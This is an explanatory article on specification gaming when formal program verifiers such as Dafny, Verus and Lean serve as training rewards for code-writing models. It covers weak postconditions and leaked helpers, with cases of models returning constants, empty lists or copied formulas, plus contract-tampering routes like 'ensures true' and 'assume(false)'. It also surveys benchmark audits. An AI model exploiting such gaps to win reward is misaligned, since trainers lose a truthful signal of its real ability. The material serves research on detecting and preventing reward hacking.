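# Specification gaming under formal verifier rewards: weak postconditions and leaked answers in code synthesis

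## How a program verifier is used as a reward

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a program meets a written specification. A program verifier automates much of this work. It takes a program and a formal specification, and accepts the program only if it can prove that the specification holds for every permitted input. Researchers who train language models to write code have started to use this verdict as a reward. The model writes a program, the verifier accepts or rejects it, and training makes programs like the accepted ones more likely. If the specification is looser than the intended task, or already contains the answer in a form the model can copy, the model can earn full reward without writing the program people wanted. This is a case of specification gaming, which means satisfying an objective as written without producing the result its designers intended.

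### Contracts and loop invariants

A code specification is usually a contract that sets conditions on the code's inputs and outputs. The example below is adapted from the linear search in the introductory tutorial for Dafny, a programming language with built-in syntax for specifications. The method searches the first `n` elements of an array for a number, `key`, and returns a position.

```dafny
method Search(a: array<int>, n: int, key: int) returns (pos: int)
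  requires 0 <= n <= a.Length
  ensures pos >= 0 ==> pos < n && a[pos] == key
  ensures pos < 0 ==> forall j :: 0 <= j < n ==> a[j] != key
{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < n
    invariant 0 <= pos <= n
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> a[j] != key
  {
    if a[pos] == key { return; }
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
  pos := -1;
}
```

The `requires` line is a precondition. The method may assume it, and any code that calls the method has to establish it; a call with an `n` larger than the array fails verification at the point of the call. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which must hold whenever the method returns. Under the first, a non-negative result is a position among the first `n` where `key` really sits. Under the second, a negative result means that `key` occurs nowhere among them. (The arrow `==>` stands for "implies".)

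The `invariant` lines are separate from the contract. Each one states a loop invariant, a condition that is true when the loop starts and still true after every pass. The programmer supplies these conditions because a verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run, so it cannot trace the program pass by pass. In the search, the important invariant is that no element before `pos` equals `key`.

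### From program to proof obligations

Dafny turns the program and its annotations into logical statements called proof obligations. If all of them are true, the method meets its contract. For the search, the obligations are roughly as follows.

- On entry to the loop, `pos` is 0. The bounds hold because of the precondition, and the second invariant holds because there are no elements before position 0.
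- If both invariants hold, `pos` is below `n`, and `a[pos]` is not `key`, then both invariants still hold after `pos` goes up by one.
- If the method returns early, `a[pos]` equals `key` and `pos` is below `n`, which is the first postcondition. The second has no force, since `pos` is not negative.
- If the loop runs to its end, `pos` is at least `n`, and by the invariant at most `n`, so it equals `n`. No element among the first `n` is then `key`, and the method may return -1.
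- Every array access stays within bounds, and the loop stops, because `n - pos` shrinks on each pass and cannot fall below zero.

Dafny translates the program into an intermediate language, Boogie, which generates the obligations for an external solver to check, according to the lecture notes for Técnico Lisboa's *Software Specification* course. Dafny's reference manual identifies this solver as Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a logical formula about integers, arrays and the like has a solution. For each obligation, the solver looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. If it can show that no such values exist, the obligation holds for all inputs, including arrays of every length.

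A rejection carries less information than an acceptance. If the two invariants are deleted from the search, Dafny reports that a postcondition might not hold because the solver lacks the intermediate facts it needs, although the executable code is as correct as before. A model that writes a correct program with a missing invariant gets the same verdict as a model that writes a wrong program. For this reason, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, train the two skills as separate tasks. In one, the model receives a correct implementation and writes only the annotations; in the other, it writes both the implementation and the annotations. They observe that most base models are far weaker at proofs than at code.

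### Dafny, Verus and Lean

Most of this work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny verifies a program and then compiles it to an ordinary language such as C#, Java or Go. Verus adds the same style of contract to Rust, a language for low-level systems code, and like Dafny, it passes its proof obligations to Z3. In Lean, an interactive theorem prover, the program is a definition and the claim about it is a separate theorem. The user or the model writes a proof of the theorem, and a small trusted program called the kernel checks it.

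The amount of automation greatly affects how often a model succeeds. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, assembled 12,504 formal specifications across the three languages and asked off-the-shelf models to write verified code for those that passed quality checks. At least one model solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, 44% of the Verus tasks and 27% of the Lean tasks, though the comparison is rough because the task sets were not identical. Tan (2026), in the MIT master's thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, attributes the gap to the solver's help. Tan chose Dafny for training partly for that reason, since a small model that almost never succeeds has almost no successes to learn from.

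Contracts, invariants and assertions are ghost code, which the verifier reasons about and the compiler leaves out of the executable. In Verus, the unbounded integer types `int` and `nat` also exist only in ghost code, and a program that tries to store one in an executable variable does not compile. Whole functions can be ghost code too. In Dafny, a function is a single expression without side effects that a contract can use by name, and the keyword `ghost` keeps it out of the compiled program. Without that keyword, the method's executable code can also call the function, so if the function computes the required answer, the method can get the answer by calling it.

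### Turning the verdict into a reward

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on outputs that software can score. When a program verifier does the scoring, the prompt might contain the signature and contract of `Search` with an empty body. The model samples several completions. A script inserts each one into the file, runs the verifier, and records a reward of 1 if the file verifies and 0 if it does not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the accepted completions more probable. Unlike supervised training, which pushes the model towards one reference program token by token, this method rewards any program that verifies.

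Both Tan and Ma and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) as a way to train models on mathematics problems. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second model to predict how much reward a half-finished answer will eventually earn, and that is hard to predict for a half-finished proof. GRPO drops the second model and compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. If the rewards in a group are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

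$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)},$$

that is, its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group standard deviation. Every token of the answer receives this same number. A positive advantage makes those tokens more likely and a negative one makes them less likely, while a clipping rule limits how much a single update can gain from shifting the probabilities.

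Suppose the model samples eight programs and two of them verify. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each accepted program gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected program gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the formula for rewards that are either 0 or 1. If a share *p* of the group succeeds, the advantage of each success is √((1 − *p*)/*p*), so rarer successes get larger advantages. If only one of the eight programs succeeds, it gets about +2.65 and the seven failures get about −0.38 each.

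The formula has no term for how a program passed verification. If seven of the eight samples are serious attempts at the search that fail because they lack an invariant, and the eighth returns a constant that happens to satisfy a loose contract, the constant gets +2.65 and each serious attempt gets −0.38. The update makes the constant more likely and the serious attempts less likely, and nothing in the training data marks this as a mistake.

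A group in which every program fails (or every program verifies) has no spread in its rewards, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt teaches the model nothing. With hard tasks this happens often. The GRPO variant DAPO discards such groups. Another remedy is partial credit. Tan's first reward was 1 for a program that verified and 0.1 for one that compiled but failed to verify, provided that neither had tampered with the contract. Ma and colleagues use the verifier's error messages instead. They sort proof obligations into kinds, such as postconditions and loop invariants, and fix the number $N_c$ of each kind $c$ before the model starts. A submission with $e_c$ failures of that kind scores

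$$r_c = \frac{\max(0,\, N_c - e_c)}{N_c},$$

and a weighted average over the kinds gives the partial credit, to which full verification adds a large bonus. A program that leaves one of two postconditions unproved thus gets half marks for postconditions. On held-out tasks from DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, the share of code-generation tasks that verified rose from 66.1% before training to 93.5% with this reward. A plain pass-or-fail reward under otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%.

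### Why trainers want the verdict

The usual reward for code is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on one chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. A program can pass them all and still be wrong on other inputs. For example, if the first line of the search body is changed to `pos := 1`, the method never checks the first element, but it still passes tests that place the key in the middle, at the end, or nowhere in a non-empty array. Dafny rejects this program because the second invariant now covers position 0 and nothing establishes that `a[0]` differs from `key`. No other invariant would make the program verify, because the postcondition is false for an array whose only copy of the key comes first.

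A learned reward model, a second neural network that estimates how good an answer is, can score any program without tests. But it only approximates correctness, and Ma and colleagues note that optimisation against it drifts towards outputs that score well without being correct. A verifier needs neither this second network nor human labels for individual answers. Tan adds that its verdict is deterministic under a fixed configuration, so a trainer can run it on as many samples as the hardware allows. The verifier is also a very reliable check of whether the code meets the contract.

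### What "verified" leaves open

The limit concerns the contract itself. Tan writes $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ for the specification in the file and $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$ for the one that would capture the task. For a program $a$, the verifier supports one inference:

$$a \text{ verifies} \;\Rightarrow\; a \text{ satisfies } \varphi_{\text{given}}.$$

The given specification, $\varphi_{\text{given}}$, may differ from the intended one, $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$. The verifier's verdict carries over to the task only if every program that satisfies $\varphi_{\text{given}}$ also satisfies $\varphi_{\text{intended}}$. The verifier cannot establish this, because the intended specification is not in the file and often exists only as a paragraph of English.

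The search method shows how easily a program can satisfy its contract without doing what was intended. If its second postcondition is removed, the body `pos := -1;` verifies, since the remaining clause restricts only non-negative results. The tutorial sets this as a puzzle, with the hint that one statement is enough. Even the full contract may be too loose. If the task was to find the first occurrence of the key, a method that searches backwards and returns the last occurrence is wrong but satisfies both postconditions. Ma and colleagues print a linear search with a tighter contract that forbids the key from appearing before the returned position, which rules out the backward search. Whether the extra clause belongs there depends on the method's intended use, which the solver has no access to.

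There are three ways a model can earn a verifier's reward without doing the task, and they need different remedies. First, the checker may be defective. A bug in the verifier or its solver may cause it to accept a false claim, or the script around it may misread the result. In either case there is no valid proof, and the remedy is to repair the software.

The model may instead change the contract. Tan's examples are rewriting a postcondition as `ensures true`, which holds for any output, and adding `requires a.Length == 0`, which excludes all non-empty arrays. A verification bypass, a construct that makes the verifier accept a claim without proof, has much the same effect. In an example from Verus's guide, the verifier accepts the claim that 2 + 2 = 5 after `assume(false)`. A trainer can guard against both by comparing the submitted contract with the original and searching the file for forbidden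 constructs.

Neither defence helps when the given contract is weak or leaky from the start. The model leaves every protected line unchanged, the verifier works correctly, and the proof is valid. Tan calls exploiting such contracts specification hacking, and identified it after rewards rose steeply in a Dafny training run. Such contracts do not always result from carelessness. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of their translated specifications by hand and found a handful that allowed trivial solutions. Some had lost a condition when a language model translated them from one verification language to another, and in others the human author had never written the condition.

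## Postconditions that accept wrong programs

One way to see how far a contract falls short of its task is to fix an input and collect every output that the contract accepts for it. Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026), in *DafnyCert*, define the strength of a specification through this set. Let $P$ be the precondition, $Q$ the postcondition and $S$ the contract that combines them. The valid inputs, for which $P$ holds, form the set $X_P$. For an input $x$, the output set is

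$$A_S(x) = \{\, y \mid Q(x, y) \,\}.$$

Silva and colleagues distinguish four cases:

- A strong contract has at least one valid input, and exactly one output for every valid input.
- A weak contract has more than one output for some valid input.
- A vacuous contract has no valid input.
- An infeasible contract has no output at all for some valid input.

The definitions assume that a method always returns the same output for the same input, so they don't cover randomised algorithms. A contract can be both weak and infeasible if it accepts two outputs for one input and none for another.

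The search contract from the previous section is weak. If the array is `[5, 5]` and the key is 5, the output set is {0, 1}, since either position satisfies the first postcondition. If the key is 7, the output set contains every negative integer, because the contract does not require -1 specifically.

If a contract is vacuous because its precondition contradicts itself, any postcondition follows and even an empty body earns full reward. An infeasible contract has the opposite effect, because no program can satisfy it and every sample fails. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark of verified software repositories, allows for infeasible contracts by accepting a machine-checked proof that no implementation can satisfy the specification. Weak contracts are harder to notice, because the correct program verifies and the flaw shows only when somebody tries an incorrect one.

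### Cowbell Packing

Tan gives an example from a task called Cowbell Packing. The method takes two integers, `n` and `k`, and a sequence of integers, `L`, and returns one integer. Its only postcondition is `ensures result >= 0`, so the body `result := 0;` verifies.

Dafny was correct to accept this body. It had to prove that the returned value is at least zero for every valid input. The body always returns zero, so the obligation reduces to 0 ≥ 0, which is true for any `n`, `k` and `L`. For every valid input, the postcondition accepts any non-negative integer, which includes the right answer and infinitely many wrong ones.

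Silva and colleagues found the same postcondition on a ladder problem, where the method should return the smallest number of rungs to add so that no step is longer than `dist`. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a `dist` of 1, the reference program returns 462. A program that always returns 0 verifies against the same contract. The reference program needs five loop invariants to verify, while the constant program needs none because it has no loop. A model that writes code better than proofs can therefore get the wrong program accepted more easily than the correct one.

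### Sorting three numbers

Most weak contracts constrain the output somewhat, and sorting shows how much each clause contributes. For the input `[3, 1, 2]`, we keep the count finite by considering only outputs of length three whose elements are 1, 2 or 3, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 outputs. A sorting contract must require both that the output is in non-decreasing order and that it is a permutation of the input, with the same elements the same number of times.

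| Condition in the contract | Accepted outputs | A cheap program that verifies |
|---|---|---|
| Same length as the input | 27 | Return the input unchanged |
| Same length, in order | 10 | Repeat the first element: `[3, 3, 3]` |
| Permutation of the input | 6 | Return the input unchanged |
| In order and a permutation | 1 | None of these |

There are ten ordered sequences of length three using the values 1, 2 and 3, since each is fixed by how many times each value appears. There are six permutations of the three values, and only `[1, 2, 3]` is also ordered. Each condition is true of a correctly sorted list, so a reader who checks a contract containing only one of them against a correct program will find nothing false in it.

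A contract can also be weak even if it allows only one output for this input. Suppose we keep the conditions on order and length but loosen the permutation condition, so that the input and output must contain the same values but can repeat them a different number of times. For `[3, 1, 2]`, the contract still accepts only `[1, 2, 3]`. But for `[2, 1, 2]`, it accepts `[1, 1, 2]` as well as the correct `[1, 2, 2]`. An author who tests the contract only on lists without duplicates will not see the difference.

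### How contracts fall short

Silva and colleagues looked for behavior that Dafny contracts left unspecified, and grouped these gaps by whether they concerned a collection's contents, its order, an arithmetic bound or the whole method. Examples from other benchmarks fit a slightly longer list of categories.

- *Only a bound or a sign.* Cowbell Packing and the ladder problem belong here. A constant usually suffices.
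- *Only a length.* One task in the vericoding benchmark that Bursuc and colleagues assembled is to compute the convolution of two lists, an operation that multiplies and sums their elements at successive offsets. The contract fixes only the length of the result, so a list of zeros of that length is enough.
- *Contents without order.* A sorting contract with only the permutation condition accepts the unsorted input.
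- *Order without contents.* With only the order condition, one repeated value will do. If the length is free as well, so will the empty list.
- *A missing case.* A LeetCode problem asks for the first and last positions of a target in a sorted array, or `[-1, -1]` if it is absent. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, report that their first contract for it failed to require each position to be either -1 or non-negative, and so accepted outputs such as `[-9, -8]`. A program still had to find out whether the target occurs, but not where.
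- *A precondition that excludes the hard inputs.* Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, discuss a method that removes the element at index `k` from an array `s`. The right precondition is `k < s.size`. With `k < s.size - 1`, the last index is no longer a valid input, and a program may return anything for it.

The precondition example differs from the others because the faulty contract can be strong. For every index that remains valid, the postcondition still allows exactly one array. Checking the outputs allowed for those indices doesn't reveal the fault, which is that the precondition accepts the wrong set of indices.

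Missing cases also occur in verified systems that experts wrote by hand. IronFleet is a distributed system in Dafny whose implementation executes each client request exactly once, even if the request arrives twice. Silva and colleagues report that other researchers disabled the code that removes duplicate requests and found that the system still verified, because the specification did not require exactly-once execution.

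### Where these contracts come from

Cowbell Packing began as an informal programming problem. Tan's first training set came from APPS, a collection of Python problems with English descriptions and test cases, which Bursuc and colleagues had turned into Dafny tasks for their benchmark. A language model wrote the Dafny contracts, and a second model judged them. This produced 883 tasks, of which 677 remained after compilation, formatting and quality checks. Another model-based tool then translated contracts between Dafny, Verus and Lean, using the target verifier's error messages to repair failed attempts.

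Those messages help with syntax and types, but they do not show when a condition has been dropped, because the contract still compiles without it. Bursuc and colleagues therefore had a model compare each translation with its source to catch changes such as a postcondition reduced to `ensures true`. This comparison cannot fix a contract that was already too weak in the source. The convolution contract, for example, was too loose in Lean, and the Verus version was too loose in the same way.

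Many programming exercises ask for a minimum or a maximum, and a full contract for these can be harder to write than the program. To state that a number is the smallest possible, the contract has to define what counts as a solution, require that one of this size exists, and require that no smaller one does. A condition such as `result >= 0` is easy to write, holds for the correct answer and compiles, so an automated translator may well produce it instead.

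In one APPS task, the Dafny contract relied on functions for splitting the input text into lines and words, but their definitions were missing. The Verus translation replaced them with functions that always return the word "dummy", and the test for valid input became `true`. Bursuc and colleagues counted 36 files with placeholder values among the 677 Dafny tasks from APPS.

Bursuc and colleagues also inspected five successful solutions for each combination of language and source. About 9% of the contracts were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. The sample contains only tasks that a model had solved, and weak contracts are easier to solve, so they may be less common in the whole benchmark. Bursuc and colleagues regard the affected tasks as "perfectly valid vericoding tasks, just different tasks than originally intended". That is reasonable for a benchmark that measures whether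 a model can meet a formal contract, but much less so when the same contracts are used as the reward for training a model to program.

Manual work reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. Ye and colleagues built VERINA's 189 Lean tasks by translating 49 from Dafny by hand, correcting a model's translations of 59 more, and adapting 81 from students' coursework. At least two authors reviewed each task. They also altered each correct example to make at least three incorrect ones (one if the output is a boolean) and made sure that the contract rejected them. Even so, *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports defects in 16 of the 189 contracts. Ye and colleagues have acknowledged and addressed 15 of them. A weak contract can reject all of a task's incorrect examples (a median of 12 in VERINA) and still accept other wrong outputs. Human experts had also reviewed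 the contracts for Xie and colleagues' 1,006 Verus problems for this fault, but later tests exposed 60 postconditions that accepted wrong outputs.

The largest reported share of errors is in CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean tasks with human-written reference contracts. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) had AI agents write their own contracts from the English descriptions and try to prove them equivalent to the references. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 references, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. Some of these errors make a contract reject correct programs instead of accepting wrong ones. The strongest agent still produced verified implementations for 34 of the flawed contracts, and it succeeded more often when the error had weakened the contract. An evaluation that checked only whether the code verified would have counted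 all 34 as successes.

Of the 80 errors, 48 were recurring mistakes in how the authors expressed a condition in Lean. Fifteen contracts joined two conditions with "and" where the second should have applied only if the first held, and twelve grouped their logical symbols wrongly. A CLEVER task that Bursuc and colleagues print shows how much damage such a mistake can do. The program should sort a list and drop its duplicates. Its contract requires the result to be in order, and adds a condition for every integer $x$:

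$$x \in \text{result} \iff (x \in \text{input} \,\wedge\, x \text{ occurs once in result}).$$

If the result is the empty list, both sides are false for every $x$, so the condition holds, and a model submitted the empty list with a valid proof. For the input `[3, 1, 2]`, the contract accepts all eight sorted selections from the three numbers, from the empty list up to `[1, 2, 3]`. Moving the brackets so that the "occurs once" condition stands outside the equivalence makes the contract infeasible, because the condition then applies to every integer and no list contains every integer. The correct version requires the input and the result to contain the same values, and separately requires that if $x$ is in the result, it occurs once.

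Contracts that language models draft for inexperienced users have a related weakness. *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications*, a newsletter post from March 2026, examines a project with machine-written specifications in TLA+ and Alloy, two languages for modelling system designs. One specification permits an import if the policy allows unsigned data or the data is signed. It then checks that signed data may be imported, which follows directly from the definition and would hold for almost any design.

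### When a weak contract is good enough

Weak contracts are sometimes appropriate. Some tasks have several right answers, such as a search whose caller will accept any position where the key occurs. Other contracts are partial by design. A proof that a program never reads outside an array is valuable even if the contract does not specify the program's output, and it may be all that engineers need when they have other evidence that the program does its job.

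Silva and colleagues allow for this by separating two kinds of judgement. Their labels "strong" and "weak" are intrinsic, meaning they depend only on the contract. Whether the contract captures the task is an extrinsic question that requires the task description. If a task has exactly one right output for each input, a weak contract must accept a wrong output. In their completed dataset, 3,323 of 3,910 benchmark methods have a contract with a certificate of weakness, but weakness implies a faulty contract only for tasks of this kind.

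A strong contract can also be wrong. If the task is to sort in ascending order but the contract requires descending order, the only output the contract allows for `[3, 1, 2]` is `[3, 2, 1]`, and every program that verifies is incorrect. Silva and colleagues found a real instance in Dafny-Synthesis, a benchmark with human-assigned labels. The contract allowed a single behaviour, which did not match the English description.

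The useful comparison is therefore between the outputs that the contract accepts and the outputs that the task allows. Write $I(x)$ for the second set. A postcondition is underconstrained if, for some valid input $x$ that the task covers,

$$A_S(x) \not\subseteq I(x),$$

which means that the contract accepts at least one output that the task does not allow. The size of $A_S(x)$ plays no part in this. For `[5, 5]` and the key 5, the search contract accepts {0, 1}. If any position will do, $I(x)$ is also {0, 1} and there is no fault. If the task asks for the first position, $I(x)$ is {0} and the same postcondition is underconstrained. It is trivial if a constant or an empty body satisfies it, as in Cowbell Packing. A precondition that excludes inputs the task covers has a similar effect, since the verifier checks nothing about those inputs.

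The literature uses "sound" and "complete" inconsistently when describing specifications. In *VERINA*, Ye and colleagues call a specification sound if it accepts only correct programs and complete if it accepts every correct program. In *VeriContest*, Xie and colleagues swap the two terms, so an underconstrained contract is "unsound" in the first paper and "incomplete" in the second.

The definition also determines whether a partial safety property is adequate, at least for training. A contract that only forbids reading outside an array is adequate if the proof only needs to show that. It is inadequate as the sole basis for rewarding a search method, because the task includes finding the key and a body that never accesses the array would earn full reward.

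The English description behind $I(x)$ may still be ambiguous. Sosso and colleagues found 13 CLEVER tasks whose reference contract was sound but matched none of the agents' contracts, because the description supported more than one defensible reading. The readings most often differed at the edges of the input domain, where a description may not settle which inputs are valid. A contract can be underconstrained on one reading and exact on another. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which applies machine-checked proofs to reported software issues, accordingly uses two separate attackers. One looks for a wrong implementation that verifies against the specification, and the other looks for a situation in which the specification and the issue disagree.

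## Helpers and predicates that contain the answer

The contract for Cowbell Packing accepts almost any number. Tan found a different fault in another task, Farm-area, whose contract accepts only the right number but also supplies a function that computes it. The version below simplifies the original precondition to plain lower bounds.

```dafny
method Solve(a: int, b: int) returns (result: int)
  requires a >= 1 && b >= 1
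  ensures result == RemainingFarmArea(a, b)
  ensures result >= 0
{
  result := RemainingFarmArea(a, b);
}

function RemainingFarmArea(a: int, b: int): int {
  a * b - a - b + 1
}
```

The formula gives the area of an `a`-by-`b` rectangle minus two crossing strips, each one unit wide. The problem only requires finding this formula. The contract includes it as the function `RemainingFarmArea` so the postcondition can refer to the required value. Because the function is not ghost code, the method can call it too, and the body shown here only does that.

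With this body, the first postcondition requires `RemainingFarmArea(a, b)` to equal itself. That holds for any function, so the solver can prove it without using the formula. It needs the formula only for the second postcondition, which holds because *ab* − *a* − *b* + 1 equals (*a* − 1)(*b* − 1), and this product cannot be negative when *a* and *b* are both at least 1. If the function mistakenly returned `a * b`, the same body would still verify, and the program would return the wrong area.

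Tan calls this fault specification leakage, meaning that the specification, or a helper it uses, contains a computable form of the answer. Tan also found leaks in predicates, which are functions that return true or false, and describes the shortcut as branching on the predicate. The thesis refers to an appendix for examples but contains no appendix, so the example here is constructed. The task is to decide whether a load of `w` kilograms can be split into two parts that each weigh a positive, even number of kilograms.

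```dafny
predicate CanSplit(w: int) {
  w > 2 && w % 2 == 0
}

method Decide(w: int) returns (yes: bool)
  requires w >= 1
  ensures yes <==> CanSplit(w)
{
  if CanSplit(w) { yes := true; } else { yes := false; }
}
```

The only step that takes thought is noticing that exactly the even numbers above 2 work. The predicate already contains this condition, so the program only has to convert the predicate's value into an answer.

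### Correct programs that show no skill

A program that uses a leaked helper is usually correct, whereas a trivial postcondition can let a wrong program earn the reward. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a trivial postcondition from FVAPPS, a Lean benchmark with machine-written specifications. The task is to find the smallest number of coins that wins every vote in an election. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all four required theorems, but it is wrong whenever a voter has to be paid. A few ordinary unit tests would expose the error.

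Unit tests cannot detect the call to `RemainingFarmArea`, because it always returns the right area. The program works for someone who only wants to compute farm areas, but a trainer can't tell from it whether the model could have found the formula. The training update also makes the model more likely to call whatever function appears in the next postcondition.

### When calling a helper is good engineering

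Calling `RemainingFarmArea` is a hack in Tan's run because the trainer wanted a model that writes algorithms, and the file already contained the only algorithm the task needed. If the function belonged to a library that ships with the finished software, calling it would be better than writing the formula out again, since two copies can become inconsistent.

The contract given to the model doesn't state this. Bursuc and colleagues put the responsibility on specification writers. They expect almost any specification to reveal at least "the spirit" of an implementation, and expect models to use it.

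There is no good reason to want a separate method for Farm-area, since anyone who can write the helper function already has the program. In ordinary verified software, the usual reason for having both is speed. The helper is a short, slow definition that a person can check by eye, and the method is a faster program that provably returns the same values. A method that just calls the helper is no faster, but it still satisfies the contract, because contracts of this kind seldom limit running time.

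Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code*, a post about the company's theorem-proving system Aristotle, quotes a postcondition from VERINA for the length of the longest strictly increasing subsequence of a list. The postcondition builds every subsequence, keeps the increasing ones, and requires the result to be one of their lengths and no smaller than the others. A program could copy those lines and return the largest length. It would be correct but slow, because a list of 30 numbers has more than a billion subsequences. The standard textbook method needs only 435 comparisons for the same list, one for each pair of numbers.

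The task description can also rule out a shortcut that the contract allows. In *ALGOVERI*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask models to implement and verify 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Some models produced a simpler algorithm than the prompt requested, such as a Union-Find structure without path compression. Union-Find records which items belong to the same group, and path compression speeds up later look-ups. The simpler version gives the same answers, so a contract that specifies only the answers accepts it.

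### Degrees of leakage

Leaks differ in how much work the model must still do to turn the contract into a program. A callable function such as `RemainingFarmArea` leaves the least, since the model only has to copy the function's name and arguments.

A predicate that decides the answer leaves the model slightly more work, because the model has to turn a condition into a result. Thakur and colleagues show this with problem 72 of HumanEval, the set of Python exercises from which they built CLEVER. The program should return true if a list `q` reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most `w`. In the leaky version of the contract, the result is true exactly when `List.Palindrome q` and `List.sum q ≤ w` both hold. Lean can evaluate both conditions, so GPT-4o joined them with "and" and used the resulting expression as the program. The proof took little more than unfolding the definitions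 and simplifying.

A third kind of contract has no helper to call but contains the whole formula. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026), in *WybeCoder*, report such a case from their own experiments on VERINA. The method `CountLessThan` should count the elements of an array that lie below a threshold. If *c* stands for an expression that goes through the array and adds 1 for each such element, the postcondition is

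$$\text{result} - c = 0 \;\wedge\; c - \text{result} = 0.$$

Both conditions are necessary because these are natural numbers, and Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. The first condition holds for any result up to *c* and the second for any result from *c* upwards, so only *c* satisfies both. The model's program evaluated the same expression and returned the result.

Some formulas give the answer only after they are rearranged. CLEVER's problem 53 asks for the sum of two integers, and Thakur and colleagues wrote its contract as `res - x - y = 0` to conceal the addition. Problem 53 was the only one that any model in their evaluation solved from start to finish.

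A leaked formula doesn't always supply the proof. Another VERINA task asks for the sum of the fourth powers of the first *n* odd numbers, and its contract gives a closed formula for 15 times the result. Dividing the formula by 15 immediately gives a program, but the model would then have to prove that the division leaves no remainder. In the solution that Gloeckle and colleagues print, GPT-5 wrote a loop that adds up the powers, and needed an 82-line proof of an algebraic identity to connect the loop to the formula.

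The mildest form is a relation from which a reader can work out the program. CLEVER's contract for the Fibonacci numbers defines when a number *n* and a value belong together, using three rules:

- 0 belongs with 0.
- 1 belongs with 1.
- If *n* belongs with *f*₁ and *n* + 1 belongs with *f*₂, then *n* + 2 belongs with *f*₁ + *f*₂.

Lean treats this as a logical statement, not a function, so a program cannot call it. But changing "belongs with" to "returns" turns the rules into the usual recursive program. Gloeckle and colleagues cite this contract as evidence that CLEVER's protection against leakage is incomplete.

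### Why exact contracts tend to leak

A strong contract allows only one output per valid input. An author can write one by stating how to compute that output or by listing properties that only the right output has. Stating the computation is often easier, but it gives the model a function or formula it can use. The contract for Farm-area is both strong and leaky for this reason. Cowbell Packing's `result >= 0` only rules out negative outputs, so it doesn't reveal the answer.

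The other two combinations also occur:

| | Leaky | Not leaky |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong** | Farm-area | Sorting, if the contract requires both order and a permutation of the input |
| **Weak** | `CountLessThan` without its second condition | Cowbell Packing |

If `CountLessThan` loses its second condition, the contract still contains the counting expression but also accepts smaller numbers. For the array `[1, 5, 9]` and a threshold of 6, it accepts 0, 1 and 2. A model could return 0 and earn the same reward as if it had copied the expression and returned the correct count, 2.

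Sorting avoids both faults because its two conditions let a reader recognise the right list without giving the steps that produce it. Many search and optimisation problems have the same structure. Dynamic programming, however, builds the best solution to a problem out of the best solutions to smaller ones, so the obvious definition of the best value is a recursive formula that is also the algorithm. Zhao and colleagues use a general definition of an optimal solution for these problems instead of a recursive one, and they acknowledge that the resulting contracts can be unnatural in Lean.

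Yes-or-no questions are harder to protect. The contract for splitting a load could state the question without the answer:

```dafny
ensures yes <==> exists x :: 0 < x < w && x % 2 == 0 && (w - x) % 2 == 0
```

The model could now discover the rule about even numbers above 2 and prove it, or it could write a program that copies the condition and tries every `x` below `w`, since Dafny can execute a search over a finite range. When there are only two possible outputs, any condition that a computer can check also answers the question, though perhaps slowly.

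Some tasks can be specified only by describing the computation itself. One HumanEval problem asks for the MD5 checksum of a text, a fixed-length code produced by a long series of prescribed steps. Thakur and colleagues note that a contract for it must describe those steps exactly. They left the problem out of CLEVER, partly because they found no popular hashing library in Lean.

### Ghost helpers

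In Dafny, the simplest remedy is to declare the helper as `ghost function RemainingFarmArea`. The compiler then rejects any executable code that calls it, so the one-line body fails. But the model can still read the definition and copy its formula, and `result := a * b - a - b + 1;` verifies. Bursuc and colleagues use ghost functions in their Dafny and Verus tasks and say that these only partly mitigate the problem.

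Ghost code gives better protection when the program cannot use the type of value that the helper returns. One task in the vericoding benchmark is to add two binary numbers stored as lists of bits. A helper, `str2int`, converts such a list to an integer, and the contract requires the result, once converted, to equal the sum of the two converted inputs. In Verus, the helper returns a ghost-only `int`, so the program has to work on the bits themselves. In the Lean version, `str2int` is an ordinary function, so a program could use it to convert both inputs and then add the integers. The model would have to write only the conversion back to bits.

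### CLEVER's non-computable specifications

Thakur and colleagues tried to prevent leakage in Lean by writing CLEVER's contracts as non-computable propositions, which are logical statements that Lean cannot settle just by running them. Annotators spent an average of 25 minutes on each of these contracts and another 15 minutes reviewing one another's work, and some contracts took more than an hour.

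The approach has a cost that Thakur and colleagues' own examples make visible. For problem 72, they replaced the leaky contract with four conditions:

1. If the result is true, `q` is a palindrome.
2. If the result is true, the sum is at most `w`.
3. If `q` is not a palindrome, the result is false.
4. If the sum is not at most `w`, the result is false.

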